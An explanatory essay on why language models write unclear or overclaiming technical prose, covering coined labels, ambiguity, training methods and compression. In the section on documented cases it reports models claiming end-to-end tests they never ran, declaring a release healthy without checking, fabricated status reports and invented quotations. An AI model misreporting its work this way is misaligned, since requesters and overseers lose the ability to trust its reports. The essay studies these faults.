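# Why language models write confident but unclear or misleading technical prose

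## Kinds of unclear writing, and how models are trained to write

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use these models to explain code, document software and summarise experiments, and increasingly to carry out technical work and report on it. Their prose is usually grammatical, well organised and confident, but readers complain about it in two ways. Some cannot work out what a passage means, while others understand it but later discover that it was wrong or more favourable than the facts justified.

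Writing is *unclear* when its intended reader cannot work out one definite meaning from the text and what they have already seen. *Overclaiming* means reporting more success, certainty or completeness than the evidence supports. The essay *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, by a heavy user of coding models, makes the same distinction between articulacy and truthfulness. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, because an accurate account of finished work can confuse the person who requested it, and an easy-to-read report can misstate what happened.

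### Four faults

Suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up a program that loads customer records into a database every night. The model's report might include the sentence "The R2 path still trips the guard on cold runs." This may well be true, but the engineer has never heard of an R2 path or a guard, so rereading the sentence will not help. A clearer version mentions only things the engineer knows about: "The version that reads files in parallel still runs out of memory when the cache is empty."

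Real cases are similar. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was working on question answering over long documents and reported that a result matched the known weakness of "R07". This was a paper's reference number that had come up during the model's work but that its reader had never seen. *Superhuman Articulacy* lists phrases from its author's coding sessions, including "3-submission backtest budget", which needed explaining even in context. A commenter then worked out a plausible meaning for it (a rolling limit on test runs), but a reader who can construct a meaning still doesn't know whether it is the intended one.

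Ambiguity is harder to notice than an unknown term, because the reader can pick one meaning and carry on without seeing the other. "The new parser replaced the old one after it corrupted twelve files" doesn't make clear which parser corrupted the files, and the engineer's next step depends on the answer. If the old parser did, the writer could say, "The old parser corrupted twelve files, so I replaced it with the new one." *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives another example, "He is in the grip of a vice", which can describe either a bad character trait or an accident with a workshop tool.

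The sentence "The change makes the import considerably more robust in real-world conditions" uses familiar words and has only one reading, but no observation could refute it. Even if the import crashes tomorrow, it may still be more robust than it was. A version that could turn out false is "The import finished on all fifty of last month's files; before the change it stopped on seven of them." Writing that sentence takes more than rewording, because somebody has to have run the fifty files. If nobody did, the honest fix is to delete the claim.

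The sentence "The import can no longer lose records" has none of these problems and is short, definite and easy to check. But if the model tested only three small files before writing it, the sentence is overconfident, even if it is true. If a fourth file loses records, it is also false. A better version states the evidence: "The import lost no records on the three small files I tested; I have not tried large ones."

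Terms the reader can't resolve, sentences with two readings, and claims too vague to be falsified are all unclear, while the last example is in plain English but overclaims. These faults interact, because nobody can check the R2 sentence until they know what it asserts. But clear writing can still be false. A reply to the *Superhuman Articulacy* essay objects that a model can state a welcome falsehood as clearly as an unwelcome truth, and that a grader who looks only for clarity will pass both.

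Whether a reader can work out what a term refers to depends on what they share with the writer. Psychologists call this *common ground*, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. In conversation, people repair it as they go. When Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car, she checks by saying "have a car?", and heDoes not finish asking his question until he confirms with "yeah". They aim for understanding that is good enough for their purpose. Someone writing an email gets no such prompts and has to guess what the reader knows. Grice's rule of Quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. A mechanic who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. The R2 sentence gives too little information, and a report that recounted every command the model ran would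 give too much. Grice's other rules include avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, and not saying things without adequate evidence. He noted that the rules can clash, as when a speaker cannot tell the listener everything they need without going beyond the evidence.

### How a model learns to write

Training begins with text prediction. Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole passage $y$ after a prompt $x$ is then a product over its $m$ tokens:

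$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $y_{<j}$ is the part of the passage before token $j$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of passages from a very large collection of documents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The objective does not take a reader into account. The target is whatever the document's author wrote next, whether or not it is clear or true, so the mix of documents is the earliest influence on the model's style.

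A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Everything done to the model after this stage is called *post-training*.

Fine-tuning on examples usually comes next. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is now prompts paired with good answers, so it picks up both the question-and-answer form and the style of whoever wrote the answers. People wrote most of the roughly ten thousand examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models, and a model trained on such examples can pick up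 the prose habits of the models that wrote them.

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) exploits this. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose. In an example that Zeng and colleagues give, the prompt asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment; one answer drafts a courteous apology and the other advises, more or less, saying you were busy. From many such choices a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give any answer a score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula ties scores to choices. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

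$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose that answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers ($y_c$) and lowers those of rejected ones ($y_r$). The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

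A reward model gives the whole answer a single score, with no separate scores for clarity or truth. That score reflects whatever swayed the people who chose between answers in the training data, including any bias towards length or polish. One baffling sentence in an otherwise good page may lower the score very little.

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Pushed too far, this yields text that scores well and reads terribly; Lambert lists repetition, sudden changes of language and a surfeit of special characters. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

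$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows when the new model often writes text that the reference would almost never have written. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied this penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

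How much protection this gives depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so if two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it ends up $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a mild, consistent tilt in the scores could harden into a habit of style.

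Some tasks need no reward model, because a program can check the result. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 puts its final answer in a marked box, and a few lines of code award 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of tests. The clarity of the prose around the boxed number doesn't affect the reward. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a derivation, which matters for *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. Trainers of reasoning models often drop the KL penalty in these runs, as Lambert reports of Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among others, which removes one of the things that keep the wording near its starting point. Some add other small rewards. DeepSeek R1's training included one for staying in a single language, and INTELLECT-2's included a slight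 penalty on length, which directly affects the writing.

When no program can check an answer, trainers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives grading instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. One widely copied set of instructions, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not clarity. More recent training uses *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each prompt. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request about a museum exhibit, with ten items ranging from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to clear and well-organised communication. Under such a rubric, a model can earn reward for its wording, provided the judge can tell good wording from bad.

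The stages no longer run in one fixed order. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists, in areas such as coding or mathematics, and merging their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists. The final model may also inherit writing habits that a specialist acquired in training where nobody graded its prose.

### What an agent has read, and what its requester has read

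An *agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps before it reports to a person, the *requester*. Its *context* is all the text it can use to predict the next token. The agent writes a request in a set format, for example to search an index or run code. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the agent continues from there. After dozens of rounds, the context contains file contents, error messages, names of test runs and the agent's own notes.

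An agent's context has a maximum length. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, once the context passed a threshold, a summary written by the agent replaced the history, which developers call *compaction*. New sessions began from documents the agent had saved earlier. The agent writes such summaries and notes for its own later use. A *coined label*, a name the agent made up along the way, can remain in them after the passage that explained it is gone.

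The requester sees hardly any of this. Jiang and colleagues count as seen only what the requester wrote, any files that came with the request, and the agent's earlier replies. Everything else that the agent read or produced is its *private context*. The requester usually reads only the final message, because reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. In the R07 case, the agent made 41 tool calls, and a requester who read through them all would have saved little time by handing the job over. Each call therefore adds to the agent's side of the record without adding to what Clark and Brennan call common ground.

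*Superhuman Articulacy* proposes two more ways training could affect writing. First, an LLM judge that receives the agent's entire context can look up what a label like "R07" means, so a report that never explains it may not lose any reward. Second, agents may write mostly for other models during training, including helper agents, automated graders, and themselves after compaction. Both are hypotheses from an author outside the AI laboratories, who reports no experiment testing either.

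## Documented cases from 2026

Most of the documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude models, partly because Anthropic describes some of the faults in its own manuals. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's safeguards and went to a few vetted partners. Both have the same parameters, so their writing should be much the same.

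### What Anthropic reported about Fable 5

Fable 5 produces *reasoning text* while it works on a problem, and it also writes messages to the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes the model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The remark comes from the alignment assessment, where it matters because reviewers read reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour. It doesn't show that the model's answers became harder to read, since a model could produce dense reasoning text and still write a clear reply.

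In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers who build products on the model, Anthropic warns that after many tool calls Fable 5 can write replies that are hard to follow. The symptoms it lists are "dense arrow-chain shorthand", deep implementation detail, overly technical phrasing and "references to thinking the user never saw". Developers can't look up that thinking either, because Anthropic gives them only a summary of it. The guide has no figure for how often this happens.

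Anthropic gives "A → B → fails" as an example of an arrow chain. Suppose the engineer with the customer database reads "retry → cache miss → fails" in a report. This could mean that the retry emptied the cache and the empty cache made the import fail, or only that the three events happened in that order and something else caused the failure. Removing the retry would help only in the first case, and she can't tell which case it is because the writer used arrows instead of verbs.

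The system card also documents overclaiming. Three of its five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers are claims made without enough evidence. The model reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly, said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not, and concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem. A claim like "I tested this end to end" is easy to understand, so readers have no reason to ask what it means. Anthropic also mentions "fabricated status reports" on long runs in its prompting guide, and says that an added instruction nearly eliminated them in its tests.

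### Phrases with more than one meaning

Anthropic's guide contains few real examples, but users have published their own. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* quotes two more coined labels, besides "3-submission backtest budget", that its author had to ask about. The commenter who guessed what the first label meant also guessed at the other two. In the table, a backtest is a trial of a method on past data, and the last column gives a different meaning the same words could have.

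| Label | The commenter's guess | Another possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "3-submission backtest budget" | A quota of backtests per submission, counted over the last three submissions | Permission to backtest three submissions in total |
| "end-of-episode parallelization" | A last search for tasks that could run in parallel, before finishing a group of changes | Running the final step of every episode in parallel |
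| "deception-affordance example" | A test case in which part of a system gets the chance to return wrong answers on purpose | An illustration of a feature that makes deception easy |

A reader can tell what each label is about, for instance that there is some limit on backtests involving the number three, but not how the nouns relate to each other. English usually shows that with small words such as "per" and "over", which the labels leave out. Somebody planning ten backtests would want to know what the limit of three applies to. The seven-word sentence "You may backtest at most three submissions" would make this clear.

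The commenter guessed sensibly and reasonably asked whether "backtest", "episode" and "deception" already had clear meanings in the project. If they did, a colleague would understand more than an outsider. Another commenter replied that having to guess like this reduces how much of a model's output people supervise.

Ordinary words can also be shorthand. In one session the model explained that "the report" was shorthand it had been using for "a specific, real deliverable". *Superhuman Articulacy* also criticizes models for changing their name for a thing from one line to the next, so that "the report" becomes "the document" or "the deliverable". The reader then has to work out whether there are three files or one. In technical writing, repeating the same term is often the only way to show that two sentences are about the same object.

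Metaphor causes a different problem. A user collected sentences from conversations with Fable 5, translated them into literal English, and noticed that the model often describes objects and abstractions as if they were characters. For example, it used "tasks wearing a question's clothes" to mean requests that look like questions, such as "Could you rename this file?", though most readers could work that out themselves.

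"The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you" is harder to understand. According to the translation, it meant that the information in the prompt goes stale and the disk is a more reliable guide to the current state. A reader can work out that they should trust the files, but not how far. Files can also be out of date or wrong, which "will not lie" appears to rule out.

A reader learns almost nothing from the sentence "The run day speaks first." A translator who had the rest of the conversation translated it to mean that running a particular task takes priority over everything else on the agenda. Without that translation, the sentence could just as well mean that results from the day of the run should settle a disagreement.

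Another developer objected to a sentence from Claude that began "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". Much of this is real engineering slang. A hung program has stopped responding, to wedge something is to leave it stuck, and a deep link opens a particular page inside an app. Somebody who knows the app could probably work out that the sentence might mean "Limit the code that runs when a study starts or ends, so that a study that stops responding can't block the link to its page." But they still wouldn't know whether to limit running time, memory or the number of handlers. If Claude meant a time limit, "Stop each handler after ten seconds" would have been an instruction they could follow.

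### Corrections to a version the reader never saw

Text that is clear to the person who asked for it can confuse later readers. In the comments on *Superhuman Articulacy*, a user describes finding an error in a shared document and asking the model to fix it. The model would then write something like "the result is 10, not 5", and explain that the other calculation had counted something twice. A new reader, who never saw the 5, may wonder who thought that was the result. This happened with both Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

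The same user later found a real example in a docstring, the short description that programmers attach to code. The code runs an eight-step procedure for working out which training data influenced a model. According to an early version of the docstring, only step 1 worked so far and the rest would follow. The revised version read "All 8 steps run end-to-end".

This was useful to anyone who remembered the old docstring. A newcomer would find it true but odd, because people normally expect all the steps of a procedure to run. Grice's rule of Quantity helps explain why. Readers assume that a writer has a reason for mentioning something, so here they might conclude that the steps are optional or that somebody recently had trouble with them. "Runs the eight-step procedure and saves the scores to a file" would tell a newcomer what the code does without suggesting either.

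A developer who asked Claude for corrected versions of a report found the same fault on a larger scale. In one heading, Claude wrote that a finding was real but that "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". It gave other findings labels such as "Retracted" and put a table of changes before any explanation of the subject. A new reader wouldn't know what the lever was or how it had been misstated.

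All of this would have been fine in a note to the reviewer who had asked for the corrections, but Claude put it in the report itself. Programmers routinely write such notes and keep them in a separate record of changes.

### Too dense or too padded

Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released after Fable 5, attracted many complaints about its prose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. One user found both Opus 5 and Fable 5 convoluted and harder to understand than any earlier models. Another approved of Opus 5 "except I have no idea what it is talking about half the time". But one user said it usually went straight to the point, and another found it more concise. Mowshowitz thought unusually many people disliked talking to it, though he had enjoyed it himself.

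These are anecdotes. The people quoted chose to post, worked on different tasks with different settings, and mostly didn't show the text they were judging. Their posts are good evidence that some users struggled, but they can't establish how many did or how often.

The critics also disagree about what is wrong. In programmers' forums, some describe long text with very little content. Others think the models compress too much and invent buzzwords to do it, and would happily read a longer version in ordinary language.

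Both groups may be right about the same reply. If a report lists a dozen checks with a four-word fragment for each, it is too long for a manager who wants only the result, but it doesn't tell an engineer enough to understand the seventh check. A reply can be padded with points the reader doesn't need and still be dense because it explains too little about the rest. Anthropic describes both habits in Fable 5. Besides the arrow chains, it warns that the model can survey options it won't pursue, explain root causes at length and write code comments that describe the next line.

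One benchmark provides some evidence that Opus 5's answers are longer than necessary. The same review reports that Opus 5 scored 73.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions, while Mythos 5 scored 70.3%. After an adjustment that penalises long answers, Opus 5 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 66%. This reversal suggests that Opus 5's lead depended on longer answers, though medical answers differ from engineering reports. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists response length, verbosity and the length of written documents among the ways Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models.

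Padding alone does not always make a text unclear. Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), an essay about machine-written descriptions of code changes, praises "Bumped dependencies", which tells programmers that someone has updated the outside packages a project relies on. The essay contrasts this with a description that begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices", but a reader can get the same meaning from either.

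The long version does include two facts missing from the short one, that the updates were small and that they reached packages the project uses only indirectly. But it then adds "where applicable", which leaves the reader unsure whether any indirect packages changed. Neither version names a package. The essay doesn't attribute the example to a particular model, so it illustrates the fault without showing which models produce it.

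### Models from other developers

There is less evidence about other companies' models, and much of it compares them with Claude. The revision fault in GPT-5.5 shows that the problem isn't confined to Anthropic. ChatGPT users also report odd metaphors, including ones about gremlins. Some programmers say they left Opus 5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because its prose was easier to read, while others find Sol wordy too. At least one prefers the prose of Kimi and GLM, two Chinese model families. These preferences are some evidence, but they don't measure how often a model's reports contain phrases that readers can't interpret. Google's Gemini hardly comes up in these discussions.

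In an older case among Chinese models, DeepSeek trained R1 with a small reward for staying in one language, because reasoning had been switching between languages, which made it hard to read. As with Mythos 5, this case concerns the reasoning text, not the final answers.

Every, a media company that tests new models on its own editorial and consulting work, found that Anthropic's models tend to extend an argument while OpenAI's GPT models tend to compress it, a difference that a single ranking for good writing would hide. Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, outscored all other models the company had tested at filling in a missing passage of an essay. GPT-5.6 Sol beat all of Anthropic's models at writing a short post for the social network X, and Fable 5.1 came near the bottom because it added a second and third idea where the brief asked for one. Every ran these tests before OpenAI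 released GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that the model uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but that its prose is in some cases denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Anthropic also warns about mannered prose, such as "a dial worth turning" where the writer means "a parameter worth varying". A reader can usually recover the meaning, but might take "dial" literally in a report about actual equipment.

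Fable 5.1 also writes fewer updates during long jobs than Fable 5 did. Anthropic says users may see nothing for minutes or receive a final message that covers only the last step. Even if every sentence in that message were clear and accurate, the user would not know what happened during most of the job.

In its review, Every found Fable 5.1 much easier to understand. Anthropic had given Every access before launch but had no input on the review. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, told colleagues, "I can actually understand what it's saying." In the writing tests, the model's output read at a seventh-grade level, one grade below Fable 5's and two below GPT-5.6 Sol's.

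A reading grade is weaker evidence than it sounds. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, looks only at the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The sentence "The R2 path still trips the guard on cold runs" made no sense to its reader. It has 10 words and 11 syllables, so the readability formula gives it a grade of 1.3, suitable for a six-year-old. The clear version, "The version that reads files in parallel still runs out of memory when the cache is empty", has 17 words and 23 syllables and gets a grade of 7, because explaining a label usually takes more and longer words than using it. The lower grade for Fable 5.1 does suggest simpler sentences, but the staff's report that they could follow the model is better evidence that it had become clearer.

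The same review shows that clear prose can still be inaccurate. Every gave Fable 5.1 source text and asked for an article containing eight to twelve exact quotations from Every's staff. The model produced 43, and of the 27 that Every could check, five were not in the source. Every found the model faithful when it had a tight brief and a limited set of sources, but less reliable when it had long documents and room to elaborate.

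In Every's tests, Fable 5.1 wrote an introduction of 805 words at medium effort and 657 at one of the higher settings. This complicates the common complaint that asking a Claude model to think harder makes it write more. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the effort setting barely changes the length of replies from Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

There is little evidence so far that Fable 5.2 writes more clearly than earlier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models, but it doesn't describe a test or give a number. Mowshowitz repeats the claim in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), but he quotes Anthropic's sentence as support, so his review isn't independent evidence. Anthropic still gives developers separate instructions for making Fable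 5.2's final reports easy to follow after long tasks.

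## What learning to predict text contributes

Every language model learns to predict text before it learns anything else, so this stage is an obvious possible cause. One hypothesis is that prediction forces a model to compress its training data. The model would keep the common patterns of expert prose but lose the rare facts that made it informative. It could then write a fluent paragraph about database imports, with the right vocabulary and a sensible order, but without any definite information.

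In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) suggested that chatbots invent facts by filling gaps in what they retained with something plausible. He compared this to a photocopier error. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled every room 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored one image for all the regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The wrong labels were crisp, so the error was harder to notice than a smudge would have been.

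The sizes involved make this believable. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 16 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text would take up at least 30 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much.

### Why prediction is compression

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how a program can use a model's predictions to store a text. The program treats the numbers from 0 to 1 as a line and gives each possible next word a stretch of it whose length equals the word's probability. It then moves into the stretch for the word that actually came next and divides that stretch in the same way for the following word. At the end, it records a number inside the last stretch. Anyone with the same model can recover the whole text from that number.

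Each binary digit, or bit, of the recorded number halves the part of the line it could be pointing to. A word with probability $p$ therefore costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If $p = 1/2$ the cost is 1 bit, and if $p = 1/1024$ it is 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1024$. The probability of a passage is a product over its tokens, so its cost is a sum:

$$-\log_2 \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log_2 \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

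After "The import failed because the server ran out of", a model might give "memory" a probability of 1/2, so the loss on that word is 1 bit. After "The import failed on file number", it might give 1,024 numbers equal probability, so the loss on the correct number is 10 bits.

Training a model to predict text minimises the average number of bits needed to encode that text, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the first stage of training at OpenAI as "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)". In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program.

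That kind of compression is *lossless*, meaning the original can be recovered exactly, but only by someone who has both the model and the recorded bits. A chatbot answers from the model alone, and the model can't reproduce most of its training text. Chiang compares chatbots to *lossy* compression, which permanently discards information, as a JPEG image does.

A model may not learn rare details because they barely affect its average prediction loss. Suppose that one training document gives the number of the file that broke an import, and the model's loss on that number is 10 bits. Learning the number perfectly removes those 10 bits once, which lowers the average loss over 15 trillion tokens by less than a trillionth of a bit per token. Now suppose that a common phrase occurs ten million times, and the model raises the probability of its last word from 1/4 to 1/2. That removes one bit each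 time, or ten million bits in all, a million times as much as learning the file number.

The model may still learn the file number, since doing so lowers the loss slightly, and with enough spare capacity and training it could learn both. But if it can't learn both, missing the file number adds little to the loss, even though that number may be the only thing in the document that an engineer needs.

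Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this order of learning in a small model. They invented people with unique names, gave each a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and trained the model on short biographies. The model quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common. Its performance then stalled at the level an ideal model would reach using these frequencies but no information about any individual. It learned who was born where only after this stall, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

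During the stall, such a model could write a well-formed biography with a plausible birthplace that was usually wrong. Learning the facts brought a new problem. As soon as the model knew about individuals, it also began making overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. (Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about errors on rare facts.)

### Which faults it could explain

A model that lacks a detail can write something vague or make something up. Suppose it is filling the gap in "The patch made the import … faster" without information about the size of the speedup. It gives "significantly" a probability of 20% and each of a hundred different percentages a probability of 0.4%. If the software always picks the most likely word, the report will contain the vague "significantly". If it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, a made-up percentage is twice as likely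 as "significantly", because the hundred percentages have a combined probability of 40%.

Developers often lower a setting called temperature to make a model favor likely words more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and "significantly" becomes 25 times as likely as all hundred percentages combined. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the effect may be small in practice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports no systematic effect of temperature on the style of real models.

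Some evidence suggests that models retain the typical form of prose. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared models with twelve *New York Times* writers and found that the writers differed more from one another in grammar than they did from the models, while the models hardly differed from one another. Its authors suggest thinking of the models' text as "averaged". But this finding concerns grammar, and a sentence with average grammar can still contain specific details, such as an exact file number.

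Lossy compression is a reasonable explanation for claims too vague to test and for definite claims that are false. It is a poor explanation for "R07", the label that Claude Opus 5 used without explaining it to its reader. Claude copied that rare, specific label exactly from its context, and losing rare details from the training data would not make a model do that.

Models also drop details they have been given. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that they often remove references when asked to improve a scientific text. A failure of memory can't explain this, since the references were in the prompt. The overall differences between human and model texts were modest, though. Given one of each, a classifier using the measured features would correctly identify which was which about 65% of the time.

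People also use the word "compression" for two unrelated things. One is an agent replacing a long context with a summary, which happens during a job, after training. The other is prose that squeezes a lot into a few words, using arrow chains and stacked nouns. Text prediction doesn't reward this kind of brevity, because its loss measures the bits needed to encode text that somebody else wrote, not the number of words the model uses.

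Compressing well also doesn't make a model worse. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo2 7B through training. At first, its internal activity carried more and more information about the text to come. Later, it lost information about the text it had just read, keeping mainly what helped prediction. Across 47 open models, those that carried less information beyond what prediction needed tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. Chiang makes a similar point about arithmetic, which is that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules and write a calculator program.

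If lost detail were the main cause of unclear prose, models that predict text better should write more clearly. OpenAI has published its models' prediction loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Yet most of the complaints described above date from 2026. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the loss figures are for OpenAI's models and most of the complaints are about Anthropic's.

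### Before and after post-training

A *base model* is a model that has had no post-training. If compression were enough to produce the typical chatbot style, base models should already have it.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested this with 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and had it write 500 more in the same style. They then compared the result with the author's own next 500 words by counting how often 66 features of grammar and style appeared in each. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Llama 3, with each size tested as a base model and as an *instruction-tuned* one, post-trained to answer questions and carry out tasks.

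The Llama base models used most stylistic features at close to the human rate. The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "consumption", one and a half to two times as often. They wrote in this dense, noun-heavy style even when the text they were continuing was informal. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, while the words that the Llama base models overused most were largely names, some of them from single, repetitive documents.

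The larger Llama models also had much the same style as the smaller ones, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. If the style came from too little capacity for details, the larger models should have shown less of it.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that, given matching prompts, post-trained models produced text that was less like human writing and easier for detectors to spot than base models' text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation* found that base models often came closer to human style in English, although most of those it tested in Czech couldn't produce coherent text. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, a developer who trains the open Olmo models says that the chatbot style is "almost entirely applied during post-training", and that base models sometimes write very well but not reliably.

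Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the style does not come from post-training and that RLHF doesn't make it worse. The study covers 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained. Each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts, on topics such as the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. A program counted 24 features, including bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided how often each appeared in a model's texts by how often it appeared in a sample of 100,000 documents from a training corpus. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both. For the 13 existing models, the average ratio was about 7 for "robust" and 37 for "delve into", but only 0.03 for semicolons.

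Four of the models came in both base and tuned versions:

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. None of the four p-values is small enough to rule out chance, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning made no difference. But the ratios for single features range from zero to about 2,000, so their averages are very noisy, and a test on them could easily miss a large effect. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. By Mahapatra's account, only the two Llama models had RLHF as well as instruction tuning, and the average rose for one and fell for the other, which is too little evidence to show that RLHF has no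 effect.

The largest ratios also depend heavily on the choice of corpus. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as Dolma, the corpus Mahapatra compared it with, because the Dolma sample contains almost no headings in the right format. Headings are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the comparison corpus for the other models, so OLMo's ratio would be about 2.6 if measured against the Pile. The 2,100 ratio accounts for roughly 96% of the average ratio for headings across all 13 models.

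The two studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Reinhart and colleagues compared each model's text with the continuation of the same document, which keeps the subject and genre the same. Mahapatra compared essays with a whole corpus of web pages, code and other text. A human essay on remote work would also contain more headings and uses of "in conclusion" than the average document, so the ratios mix the effects of genre and training. Reinhart and colleagues have the better evidence on whether post-training changes style.

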